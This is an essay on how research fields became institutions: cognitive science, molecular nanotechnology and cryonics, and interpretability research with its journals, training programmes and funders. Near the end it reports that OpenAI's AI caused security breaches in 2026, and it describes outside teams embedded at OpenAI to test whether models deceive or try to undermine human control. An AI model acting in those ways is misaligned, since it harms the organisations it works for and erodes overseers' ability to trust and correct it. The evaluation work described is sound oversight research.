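- the disciplines in which the faculty of cognitive science programmes had taken their doctorates
- the courses that the programmes required

Psychology dominated both the affiliations and the citations. Fewer than 10 per cent of the affiliations were with cognitive science departments or programmes. None of the faculty had a background in anthropology, and no programme required a course in it. The mix of disciplines varied by university. Psychologists were prominent at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, linguists at Johns Hopkins and neuroscientists at Central European University.

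Núñez and his colleagues concluded that the field had "failed to transition to a mature inter-disciplinary coherent field". They also found that it lacked the "hard core" of shared assumptions that, according to the philosopher Imre Lakatos, members of a successful research programme build on. Cognitive science also did not meet Turner's definition of a discipline, because many of the people awarding its degrees had trained in something else.

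The citation evidence is the weakest part of the study. Núñez and his colleagues used hierarchical clustering, which groups the most similar journals, then merges similar groups until all the journals form one tree. In *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, Schunn (2019) objects that this method always produces a tree, even when the data do not have that shape. A journal that draws equally on psychology and linguistics has to go on one branch. He also points out that in the study's own results, the core cognitive science journals formed a tighter group over time and moved away from the traditional psychology journals.

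Counting citations by journal can also hide a discipline's influence. Bender cites an article on beliefs about death and ancestors in rural Madagascar. More than half of its 51 references were to anthropology, but only two of those had appeared in anthropology journals, since anthropologists often publish in books. Anthropology is also smaller than psychology. The American Psychological Association has over 118,000 members and the American Anthropological Association about 10,000, so psychologists would outnumber anthropologists in any journal that treated them equally.

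Bender offers the society's second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, as a more encouraging sample. About 12 per cent of the contributions to its themed collections between 2009 and 2018 involved anthropology or culture. But its editors recruit work from outside the mainstream, and its largest collection was a debate about anthropology's role in cognitive science, so some of that 12 per cent is discussion of why anthropology is missing. Bender accepts the evidence on training and courses, which none of these objections affects.

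Other counts confirm that psychology had taken over much of the journal. Gentner looked at the first two issues of *Cognitive Science* in each decade and found that psychologists' share rose from about a quarter in 1978 to over half in 2008. Cooper (2019), in *Multidisciplinary flux and multiple research traditions within Cognitive Science*, used a larger sample, the fields that authors listed when they submitted papers. Gentner reports his figures, which add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because authors could list several fields:

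| Field | 2002–2006 | 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| Linguistics | 21.3% | 25.2% |
| AI and computer science | 25.3% | 11.6% |

Psychology's share had stopped growing, but the share from AI and computer science had more than halved. This decline worried Cooper most, because computational models had been the main thing the disciplines had in common.

### A meeting place

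Gentner asked two founders whether they had wanted a single integrated science. Norman replied that he "most definitely did NOT believe" there would ever be one coherent view of cognition. Collins said that he and the others had just thought AI, psychology and computational linguistics were addressing related issues and needed a journal. Cooper likewise argues that many early researchers never intended to merge the disciplines, and that Lakatos's standard is the wrong one for an entire discipline.

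Both founders gave their answers forty years later, after reading an article that called their field a failure. Miller, writing before the controversy, remembered an "original dream of a unified science" that still appealed to him, though he now preferred to speak of the cognitive sciences in the plural. The 1978 report stated a common objective, to discover the mind's representational and computational capacities and how the brain realises them. The founders probably wanted different things, but they did not have to agree on a goal to start a journal.

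Whatever they intended, a meeting place may be worth having. Gentner compares cognitive scientists to a group of people who have six languages among them and a common problem to solve. They are unlikely to invent a seventh language, but each can learn one or two of the others, and she expects the most productive exchanges to involve two or three disciplines at a time. Schunn adds that variety protects a young field. If every department relied on neuroscience, a cut in neuroscience funding would hurt them all. He also doubts that it is fair to judge so young a field by whether its members agree, because even cognitive psychologists still disagree about whether people forget mainly because memories decay or because other memories interfere.

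The history of connectionism is good evidence for this view. The turning point was a small conference in San Diego in June 1979, where neuroscientists, psychologists, AI researchers, mathematicians and electrical engineers found that their projects had much in common. Geoffrey Hinton, then a visiting scholar, was one of the organisers. Today's neural networks descend from the work that followed, so cognitive science helped produce a major technology by including people who rejected its main theory.

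Núñez and his colleagues answered eleven commentaries in *For the Sciences They Are A‐Changin’* (2020). They still concluded that cognitive science had begun as a multidisciplinary field, in which separate disciplines cooperate, and had stayed one. They again stressed that it lacked a common core and a consistent curriculum. Teachers had long known about the curriculum problem. *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science* (Stillings, 1993), published when the society was 14 years old, reports on a workshop that the National Science Foundation held to recommend directions for undergraduate teaching.

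The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what to call them. Cognitive scientists kept a journal, a society and dozens of degree programmes going for decades without agreeing on their central problems, their methods or what students should learn. Gentner is right that this need not be a failure if the purpose is to exchange ideas. It is a more serious problem if a field's members have to tell outsiders which results to rely on, because they have no common standard for judging those results.

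In practice, cognitive science's largest discipline filled the gap with its own standards. Gentner complains that the journal's reviewers had come to require experiments with human subjects in every paper, even when the contribution was a computer simulation. She wants reviewers to stop requiring them and review boards to include all the constituent disciplines. That would help the modellers who still want to take part, but many AI researchers have moved to industry, where their projects do not require them to think about how minds work. Bender (2022), in *Introduction to topiCS Volume 14, Issue 4*, notes that the debate over Núñez's article had paid much less attention to AI researchers' withdrawal than to the loss of anthropology and philosophy.

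## Molecular nanotechnology and cryonics: two fields stalled by conflict with established scientists

Cognitive scientists won university posts without agreeing on a theory. Supporters of molecular nanotechnology and of cryonics each had a clear central idea, a popular book and plenty of press coverage, but neither group gained a secure place in universities. Molecular nanotechnologists want to build objects by placing molecules with atomic precision. Cryonicists store the newly dead at very low temperatures, hoping that future doctors can revive them. Both groups fell out with the scientists whose help they most needed, but many of those scientists also thought the ideas could not work.

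### Drexler's assemblers

Chemists usually mix huge numbers of molecules and let them collide at random. In 1981 the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed positioning reactive molecules precisely, so that a machine could build a complex structure one reaction at a time. He described such machines, which he called assemblers, in *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book for general readers. Assemblers would bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern", according to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*. Drexler expected them to make goods without pollution, greatly extend human life and help people settle the solar system. He also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth.

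Drexler made the full technical case later. He received a doctorate in molecular nanotechnology from MIT in 1991 and turned his thesis into *Nanosystems* (1992), an analysis of factories that would fit on a desk. One of his proposed reactions adds carbon to a surface. A tool with a highly reactive carbon atom at its end pushes that atom into a strained double bond on the surface. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks one part of its own double bond to the carbon, and pulls away, which breaks the rest and leaves the atom on the surface.

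### The exchange with Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. Reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 drew him into nanotechnology, but he became Drexler's best-known critic. In 2001 he wrote in *Scientific American* that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". Smalley argued that a machine would need a finger to control each atom near the reaction. The fingers would be too fat to fit in the space, since they are also made of atoms, and too sticky, since an atom might bond to a finger and fail to come off. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, later quoted the "magic fingers" line against Smalley.

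Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it that December with three more letters. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange as a dispute over whether such machines are physically possible.

Drexler wrote that he had never proposed machines with fingers. His machines would position whole molecules rather than single atoms. Enzymes already guide reactions without fingers, and so do ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins.

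Smalley took the comparison with enzymes literally. He agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said that they work only in water and so cannot build anything unstable in water. Living things make no steel or silicon crystals, so he asked how an assembler would make a laser. He also asked where the assembler would get its enzymes and how it would detect a damaged one. If Drexler meant to do without water, Smalley wanted to know what chemistry he would use.

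Drexler answered that his factories contained no enzymes. Conveyors and computer-controlled arms would bring the molecules together, and spare components would replace any that failed. Keeping molecules apart until they were meant to react would prevent most unwanted reactions. Chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site could do some of what water does around an enzyme. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, for example by depositing them from a gas.

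In the last letter, Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. For the right reaction to happen, the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions. If a reaction involves 20 atoms, for example, it takes 60 numbers to describe their positions, three for each atom. A rigid arm can set only six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. Smalley thought that with so little control, very few reactions would work reliably. Drexler had already argued that the arm need not control the rest, because atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, and that if a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer could choose different conditions or a different target.

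Smalley's point about water was the weaker of his arguments. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) gives a counterexample, the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis, which does not operate in ordinary watery surroundings. Smalley's question about the list of reactions was better, and Drexler had no list of demonstrated reactions. Drexler relied on the calculations in *Nanosystems*, which he said had withstood a decade of scrutiny. But the lack of a published refutation may only mean that few chemists have checked them.

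Both men also had policy aims. Smalley had spent a decade promoting a national research programme and feared that frightening stories would reduce public support for it. After reading essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed self-replicating robots were possible, he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Drexler thought that the dangers were a reason for the United States and its allies to do the research first, and that false reassurance would eventually cause a backlash.

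### Public money and an official review

Drexler had popularised the word "nanotechnology" as a name for assemblers, but by then most researchers used it for something else. So many chemists and materials scientists had adopted it for their own work that he renamed his goal "molecular manufacturing". Researchers who study network internals have also quarrelled over a word, "mechanistic".

The American government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate its agencies' research. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres. This definition covers much of chemistry, electronics and materials science, and the Council's examples include smart windows, water purification and flexible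 electronics for bandages. Agencies report their spending under five headings, such as foundational research and infrastructure, but there is no heading for molecular manufacturing.

The president requested a record $2.2 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2025, according to the *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget*. The request for 2026 was about a third lower, at $1.45 billion, and brought the total since 2001 to nearly $47 billion. Luke Muehlhauser, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), writes that the initiative largely excluded Drexler and preferred more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. If politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's vision rather than in products such as stain-free trousers, as The New Atlantis (2004) argued, then his popular writing helped fund his rivals' research.

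Drexler had asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review. A National Research Council committee soon came close to providing one, though its official task was to judge whether molecules can assemble themselves into useful materials and devices. They clearly can, since the about 55 proteins and several RNA molecules of a bacterial ribosome will assemble themselves in a test tube. The committee also decided to consider the harder question of whether factories could build complex products from molecules.

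One difficulty is that small error rates add up. If each step fails with probability $p$ and nothing corrects the failures, the chance of completing $n$ steps without an error is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If one step in a million fails, a product that takes a million steps comes out right 37 per cent of the time, and one that takes ten million steps comes out right about once in 22,000 attempts. Ordinary factories remove bad parts at each stage. A molecular factory would have to do the same, and the committee added that it would need to be very fast and waste almost no energy.

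Some experiments had made partial progress. Researchers had used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can move atoms with a very fine tip, to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. An Australian project had put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. But these experiments were slow and very difficult. The committee concluded that the reliability of such factories was very hard to predict and that no experiments seemed to exist to support a prediction, as quoted in the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. It recommended experiments to supply "ground truth for abstract models". The committee therefore did not accept Smalley's claim that assemblers were impossible, but it did not consider Drexler's calculations sufficient either.

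### Cryonics and the cryobiologists

Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, took the idea of cryonics from a 1931 science fiction story, according to Best's *A History of Cryonics*. He presented it to the public in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). Cryonicists have to assume that cooling preserves enough of the brain and that future medicine will be able to repair both the damage from freezing and whatever killed the patient.

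The scientists best placed to help cryonicists were cryobiologists, who study how low temperatures affect living things. *Cold War* (Darwin, 1991) gives a detailed history of how the two groups fell out. Mike Darwin was a leading cryonicist who called himself one of the generals in this war, and parts of his account rely on private conversations, but he also quotes letters and minutes.

At first, some cryobiologists were on friendly terms with cryonicists. In 1968 the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe advised a New York cryonics group by telephone on freezing its first patient. Armand Karow accepted the group's money for his research and wrote a column for its newsletter. Within about two years, colleagues had pressed Karow and others to leave the cryonicists' scientific advisory board. Rowe later often compared reviving a frozen person to turning hamburger back into a cow.

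Part of the dispute was about whether ice would form inside a cryonics patient's cells. On Australian television in 1990, the embryo researcher Alan Trounson insisted that it would, and that it would destroy them. When tissue cools slowly, ice forms outside the cells and draws water out of them, so they dry out but do not freeze inside. Ice forms inside the cells if they cool too fast for the water to escape. Darwin cites figures from a review by the cryobiologist Peter Mazur, who put the rate above which this happens at about 3°C a minute for embryos and 40°C a minute for some white blood cells. Cryonics patients cool at about 0.06°C a minute. Darwin seems to have been right that they cool too slowly for ice to form inside their cells, but drying out can also injure cells, and the absence of ice inside them does not show that the brain keeps a person's memories.

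The professional break came after Darwin showed slides of a cryonics procedure at the Society for Cryobiology's annual meeting in June 1981. The session's chairman had invited him to speak, but a cryobiologist later told him that the Society's officers were angry and worried about press coverage. That September the Society's president, Harold Meryman, wrote in a draft statement that encouraging people to pay for freezing "borders more on fraud than either faith or science". Darwin threatened to sue over the word "fraud", and the Society removed it. In the final version, reprinted in *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010), the Society called the practice "an act of faith, not science".

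In 1982, about 46 per cent of the Society's 395 members voted on the statement and on new bylaws. Of those voting, 93 per cent approved the statement and 92 per cent the bylaws. The Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995) still contained the new rule, which let the governors, by a two-thirds vote, refuse or expel anyone whose conduct they considered harmful to the Society, including people who froze the dead "in the anticipation of their reanimation". The governors could therefore exclude cryonicists for practising or promoting cryonics, whatever the quality of their other research, but the rule did not exclude them automatically, as Darwin implied on television.

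In 1985 the governors voted ten to none, with one abstention, not to publish two abstracts by cryonicists about cooling dogs and replacing their blood. According to the minutes, they considered publication "detrimental to the Society". The following year, Mazur wrote to the Society's lawyer that cryonics had no scientific validity and that a link with it would damage cryobiologists' careers. He was most troubled by cryonicists whose papers were scientifically adequate.

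The Society dropped the rule in December 2017. In a new statement the following year, it called cryonics "an act of speculation or hope, not science" and outside its purview. Cryonics (2018), a magazine for supporters, announced that the Society was "No Longer Openly Hostile".

### Conflict or feasibility?

In his study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser suggested that advocates of both fields had helped provoke this hostility. They sought popular attention before doing much technical work, which annoyed scientists who felt their own research deserved the attention more. They also spoke dismissively of chemistry and cryobiology, the disciplines most likely to provide recruits and research money. Chemists and cryobiologists responded with boundary-work to keep them out.

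He warned that these were "merely my rough impressions" after reading and skimming various histories. He was very uncertain whether the conflict had made much difference, and he acknowledged that doubts about feasibility might explain everything. His account of cryonics also isn't independent of Darwin's, since *Cold War* is the one chapter he recommends on the subject.

The timing supports him only partly. Ettinger began with a popular book, but Drexler published a scientific paper five years before his own popular book. Drexler's book also recruited Smalley, so popular writing can attract scientists as well as drive them away. Darwin disparages cryobiology in his 1991 article, calling it "a drab, overspecialized discipline", but he also says that cryonicists criticised cryobiologists only mildly until the mid-1970s, after many cryobiologists had turned against them. Darwin is not a neutral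 source, but if he is right, the conflict caused some of the disparagement.

Doubts about feasibility help explain why so few people chose cryonics, which the conflict alone does not explain. The Society for Cryobiology could not stop members of the public from signing up, yet only about 250 people had been through the procedure by 2017. Cryobiologists' public criticism may have put some people off, but most would probably have been sceptical without it.

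But a doubtful goal does not always keep scientists away. Darwin points out that in the 1970s researchers welcomed money from patients' groups to work on repairing spinal cords, which most doctors thought impossible. Governments had also spent about $20 billion on fusion over forty years without producing any usable power. Researchers in both areas, however, could publish smaller results along the way. Drexler wrote that molecular manufacturing could not come from "a collection of uncoordinated science projects", which left a chemist with one ordinary grant little to do, whereas the phage researchers of the 1940s could finish a useful experiment in a few days. Cryonicists had a chance to take smaller steps in 1974, when the cryobiologist Jerome Sherman offered to test their methods and try to improve them, but they could not afford the work.

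Both fields probably stalled because neither group could show enough intermediate results to attract scientists, and the conflict then made such results harder to produce and publish. This could have happened even if the critics were wrong to call the goals impossible, because nobody could demonstrate much progress towards them with the tools available. The evidence that the conflict itself did damage is stronger for cryonics, where the governors rejected the 1985 abstracts for reasons other than their quality.

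Experiments could help separate the two explanations. For molecular manufacturing, a laboratory could repeat several mechanically guided reactions thousands of times and measure how often each fails. For cryonics, independent neuroscientists could check whether the connections between brain cells survive the procedure, without judging whether anyone will ever repair them. If the results were good and universities still refused to hire people in the field, the conflict would look like the more important cause. Poor results would favour the critics but would not settle the matter for everyone. Moen (2015), in *The case for cryonics*, argues only for a small but non-negligible chance of success, which is hard to refute.

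Historians could also look for cases that separate the two causes, such as a country where advocates and established scientists stayed on good terms. If the field stalled there too, feasibility would be the more likely reason. Referees' reports on rejected grant applications might also show whether the referees objected to the proposed work or to the applicant's associations. The 1985 minutes record this for two abstracts, but to explain why a whole field stalled, historians would need similar records for many more decisions about grants and jobs.

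## The institutions built around the study of network internals

Researchers who study network internals can produce small results quickly, which molecular nanotechnologists could not do. A student with one graphics processor and a small open model can finish a useful experiment in a few weeks. Since 2017 these researchers have built shared tools and founded journals, training programmes and a company valued at more than a billion dollars. Most of these institutions are about five years old or younger, and a handful of companies probably provide most of the money.

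### From scattered studies to Distill

Barez and colleagues trace the subject back to the connectionists of the 1980s. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread a concept over several units, and that some of its units stand for features people can recognise. In 1991 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman studied a network that read sentences one word at a time. He found the few directions in which its activations varied most and used them to plot the network's path through a sentence. Other researchers soon drew what some networks had learned as diagrams of states and the steps between them.

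This work did not make interpretability a distinct area of AI research, but interest grew once large networks began to work well. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus looked inside AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and found that its early layers detected edges while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Between 2016 and 2019 language researchers relied heavily on probing, which involves training a small classifier to predict a property of a word or sentence, such as whether a word is a noun, from one layer's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the layer contains that information.

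*Distill*, an online machine learning journal that opened on 20 March 2017, gave some interpretability researchers a place to publish. Nielsen (2017) explained in *Distill* that its articles would ideally combine explanation, code, data and interactive graphics, so that readers could work directly with the models. This suited researchers studying internals, who often had to show readers hundreds of images to make a point. Later that year, Chris Olah and colleagues published a *Distill* article on feature visualisation. They started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise one unit's activation, which produced a picture of what the unit responds to most.

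Olah, by then at OpenAI, and his colleagues followed this with Circuits, a series of articles published from March 2020 to April 2021. They argued that features are connected into algorithms that people can understand. In one example, a unit that detects cars gets its input from units that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. It responds most when the windows are at the top and the wheels at the bottom.

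The editors thought of *Distill* as a small journal that made unusual kinds of research respectable. Distill (2018) admitted that authors and editors often knew one another socially, so the journal had to bring in independent editors to handle conflicts of interest. It also made its reviews of published articles public. Volunteers ran the journal, and on 2 July 2021 they began a pause that was planned to last a year but became indefinite. Distill (2021) blamed burnout and the friction of running a journal, and said the team was no longer sure that a journal was better than encouraging authors to publish their own work. *Isis* outlived its founder because trained historians of science had jobs that rewarded them for writing and reading it. *Distill* had excellent articles but no comparable group whose careers depended on it.

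Olah had meanwhile helped to found Anthropic, and in December 2021 the company began publishing its own series, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, on transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. By November 2025 the series listed 47 items, including 17 collections of small updates, as well as exercises, videos and software. Researchers would struggle to publish most of this material in an ordinary journal, and it helps newcomers learn the craft. Anthropic has also published comments and replications by outside researchers alongside some of the main papers. Still, the company decides what appears, and no outside editor can reject a paper or insist on another experiment.

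### Peer review

Much of the field's work still reaches readers without formal review. In their overview of methods, Barez and colleagues use two colours to separate formally published work from work that has had no peer review. Researchers who want review have mostly gone to machine learning conferences and their workshops. Language researchers have run the BlackboxNLP workshop since 2018, and the International Conference on Machine Learning held a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024. Workshops bring together people with the same interests better than conferences with thousands of papers do, but a workshop paper usually counts for little in an academic career.

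*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), founded in 2022, takes submissions at any time. Reviewers decide whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. They do not have to judge whether a result is new or important enough, so a careful replication has a fair chance of being published. But TMLR covers all of machine learning, and its editors cannot set standards just for the study of network internals.

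In 2026 a group of researchers announced a journal for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The founders of the Alignment Journal think that traditional journals are slow and seldom know the alignment literature, and that conference reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated. They also complain that online forums give deep expert attention to only the most popular work. They plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper. One version of their formula is

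$$\text{pay} = m\,(100 + 20p) + 100w + 300a$$

in dollars, where $p$ is the number of pages and $w$ the number of weeks by which the review beats a four-week deadline. The multiplier $m$ is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, and $a$ is 1 for the reviewer who also writes a public summary. A standard review of a 20-page paper, one week early, earns $600. An excellent one, two weeks early and with the summary, earns $1,500.

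The founders expect to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so review would add 1.5 to 6 per cent. That seems cheap if the reviewers find serious errors. But payment could weaken the sense of duty that makes people review for free, and many government researchers may not accept it.

The summary, which the founders call a reviewer abstract, appears beside the authors' own abstract. It describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work, and who should read it. Most journals print only the paper, so readers never learn what worried the reviewers. Authors need not agree with the reviewer abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if nobody can find acceptable wording. Reviewers stay anonymous until the decision. If the editors accept the paper, they normally publish the reviewers'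 names. If they reject it, the names remain secret, but the authors may publish the discussion.

The founders tried some of this on the proceedings of a 2025 conference called ODYSSEY. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the abstract, which came to about $850 a paper. They had worried that authors and reviewers would quarrel over the abstracts, but there was very little conflict. The first reports arrived promptly but later replies were slow, perhaps because the offer did not reward replies. The conference's deadlines may also explain the difference, so the trial is weak evidence of whether the money worked.

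By September 2026 the Alignment Journal was inviting selected authors to submit, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Eight senior editors make its scholarly decisions by consensus, and two managing editors run it. It also has seven advisers, one of whom can serve as an ombudsman and hear complaints against editors. A pooled fund for AI safety paid for the first year. The journal belongs to a non-profit organisation, Principles of Intelligence, but expects to become independent.

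Its scope will disappoint many people who study network internals. A paper's main claim should still matter if any particular model or dataset is removed. The editors reject without review any paper that reports what someone found in a model "without a formal claim about what such findings can establish", so a good description of one circuit in one model would have to be published elsewhere. The rule guards against collecting unrelated observations, but biologists learned a great deal from describing one virus carefully before they had a general theory. The board seems better suited to learning mechanics, the proposed mathematical theory of how training shapes networks. Two of its editors, Daniel Murfet and Andrew Saxe, work on the theory of how networks learn.

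The editors also want negative results, including refutations of published papers. *Mutation Research* made room for negative test results in the 1970s. People who study network internals need something similar, because otherwise a researcher who spends months failing to confirm a circuit has little to show for the work.

AI may reduce the human labour that review requires. The Alignment Journal intends to let authors and reviewers use it freely. Its founders point to a trial at a 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, where 22,977 papers each received an AI review for under $1. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality, especially for finding technical errors. The AI was weaker at judging whether a paper was new or important, and about half of the reviewers said it missed problems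 that a person would have caught.

*Mirror* describes itself as a fully automated journal of AI interpretability, in which language models research language models and write the papers. Much of the research is mechanistic interpretability. *Mirror* could relieve the shortage of researchers and publish dull but necessary checks that people don't want to spend a month on. But a large supply of papers will make it harder for human readers, who have limited time, to find the important ones. People also want to study internals partly because they don't fully trust language models, so they would need an independent way to check a model's account of another model, perhaps by testing the same method on networks whose contents they already know.

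### Training in weeks and months

Newcomers can learn the basic methods without enrolling at a university. ARENA, a course in London, teaches people who know some programming and mathematics to build and examine networks, and puts its exercises online for free. MATS, which began in late 2021, pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for a project. Both programmes cover interpretability among other subjects. Anthropic announced its own fellowships in late 2024.

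| Programme | Length | Size | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 4 to 5 weeks | About 30 people at a time | Practical skills and a short project |
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, often with an extension of six months or more | 120 places planned for summer 2026 | A research project with a mentor |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 to 6 months | 10 to 15 people planned for the first group | A paper, with pay and computing provided |
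| Doctorate | Usually 4 to 6 years | A few students per supervisor | A thesis and a degree |

MATS surveyed its early alumni in 2024, and fewer than half replied. Of those who did, about half had jobs or internships in alignment and nearly a third were doing alignment research independently. Alumni who had left the field were probably less likely to reply. Anthropic reported that more than 80 per cent of its first fellows had produced papers and more than 40 per cent had later joined the company full time. Like Beadle's count of Rockefeller grantees who won Nobel Prizes, these figures don't show how much the programmes helped, because the programmes choose talented people, many of whom might have found similar jobs anyway. A comparison with applicants who just missed a place would be more convincing.

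The programmes resemble the Cold Spring Harbor phage course, which brought physicists into biology within weeks. But unlike many MATS fellows, most people who took that course had a doctorate or were completing one. A doctoral student learns to criticise a whole literature and has years to change direction after a failed project, while a fellow has about three months to produce something and so prefers a question that can be answered in that time. Short programmes are therefore good at increasing the number of people who can use existing methods, but less suited to producing someone who will spend three years finding out that a popular method doesn't work.

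Universities do train people more slowly, usually within computer science. David Bau runs a large group at Northeastern University in Boston, for example, and others work in Israel, Britain and elsewhere. Barez and colleagues' survey has 27 authors, of whom 18 list a university affiliation, across 12 universities, and only one lists Anthropic. Each of those universities therefore has at least one person with an active interest in the subject. The list doesn't show what proportion of the field works in universities, because an Oxford researcher led the survey and probably recruited more academics than a company researcher would have.

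The study of network internals still fails Turner's test for a discipline, because hardly anyone who teaches it has a degree in it. The professors trained in computer science, statistics, linguistics or physics, and their students will mostly compete for jobs in computer science departments. This need not hold the subject back at first. Weaver's biochemists and geneticists also worked in existing departments for decades before universities set up molecular biology departments.

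### Who pays

The best-known company teams have been at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI has had one too. Company researchers can study the strongest models with a lot of computing power, and they usually earn far more than professors. But their employer can change their team's goal at short notice.

Outside the companies, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Early that year it offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, several of which involved network internals. Governments have given less. The US National Science Foundation gave $9 million for a shared research facility, described in the next part, and in 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research of all kinds.

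Investors have recently put in larger sums. Goodfire, a San Francisco company, sells tools for examining and changing networks. In April 2025, the law firm that advised it announced that it had raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic (Pillsbury, 2025). In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes two lines of business: helping customers train and monitor their models, and looking inside scientific models for knowledge that people do not yet have. The company's partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. Unlike seismologists, who had a single customer interested in bombs, Goodfire has customers in medicine and biology who would still have reasons to pay if AI companies lost interest.

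Companies do not publish what they spend on this research, so any estimate of how concentrated the money is will be rough. Suppose Goodfire spends its $200 million over three years, or about $67 million a year. Suppose also that the AI laboratories together employ 100 people on network internals, at $700,000 each including computing, which makes $70 million. If philanthropists and governments add $30 million, the companies' share is

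$$\frac{67 + 70}{67 + 70 + 30} \approx 82\%$$

Even if both company figures are double the true values, the companies' share is still about 70 per cent. The number of employees, their cost and the $30 million are guesses, but the companies would provide most of the money with any plausible numbers.

The sources of funding also overlap. Anthropic has its own team, pays fellows and owns part of Goodfire. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. A sharp fall in the value of AI companies could therefore reduce laboratory budgets, venture capital and philanthropic grants at the same time. The Rockefeller Foundation cut its grants during the Depression, but molecular biologists already had posts in established university departments.

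### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The acquisition price under discussion was at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had helped write the Circuits articles while at OpenAI and had since moved to Goodfire.

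Goodfire reportedly declined to sell because it thought it could do more good as a separate company. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it as one of four outside organisations that would have internal access to examine its models and safeguards. Depending on the task, the assessors can see versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the people who built them.

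Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The terms support his view, since OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

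The other assessors have a more public role. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether its models try to undermine human control. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

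In September, Altman promised outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Mowshowitz argues that the November terms fall short of that promise. They are also temporary, and OpenAI chooses whom to admit. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

The arrangement brings outside specialists much closer to a leading laboratory's unreleased models. If Goodfire finds a real fault during training and publishes the method it used, other laboratories could try that method on their own models. But readers will learn little about how often the method fails if Goodfire publishes only favourable examples, and it has a commercial reason to emphasise successes because it sells the platform that its researchers will use.

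### Shared tools and closed models

Outsiders without such an agreement rely on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Meta, Google and several Chinese companies have released some. With the weights, a researcher can record every activation, force the quotation unit from the earlier example to zero and see whether the output changes. She can also send her code to a colleague, who can repeat the experiment on the same network. The seven T phages likewise gave molecular biologists common material to experiment on, but researchers studying networks have not agreed to concentrate on a few models.

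Neuronpedia is a free website where people can look up a feature, read the passages that activate it most and test what happens when they strengthen it. Google DeepMind released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models in 2024, with over 30 million features, and Neuronpedia lets people browse those features without training anything or owning a graphics processor. Its developers made the code public in 2025, so others could keep a copy running if the site closed. A shared catalogue can spread mistakes, because people may reuse a feature's label without checking it.

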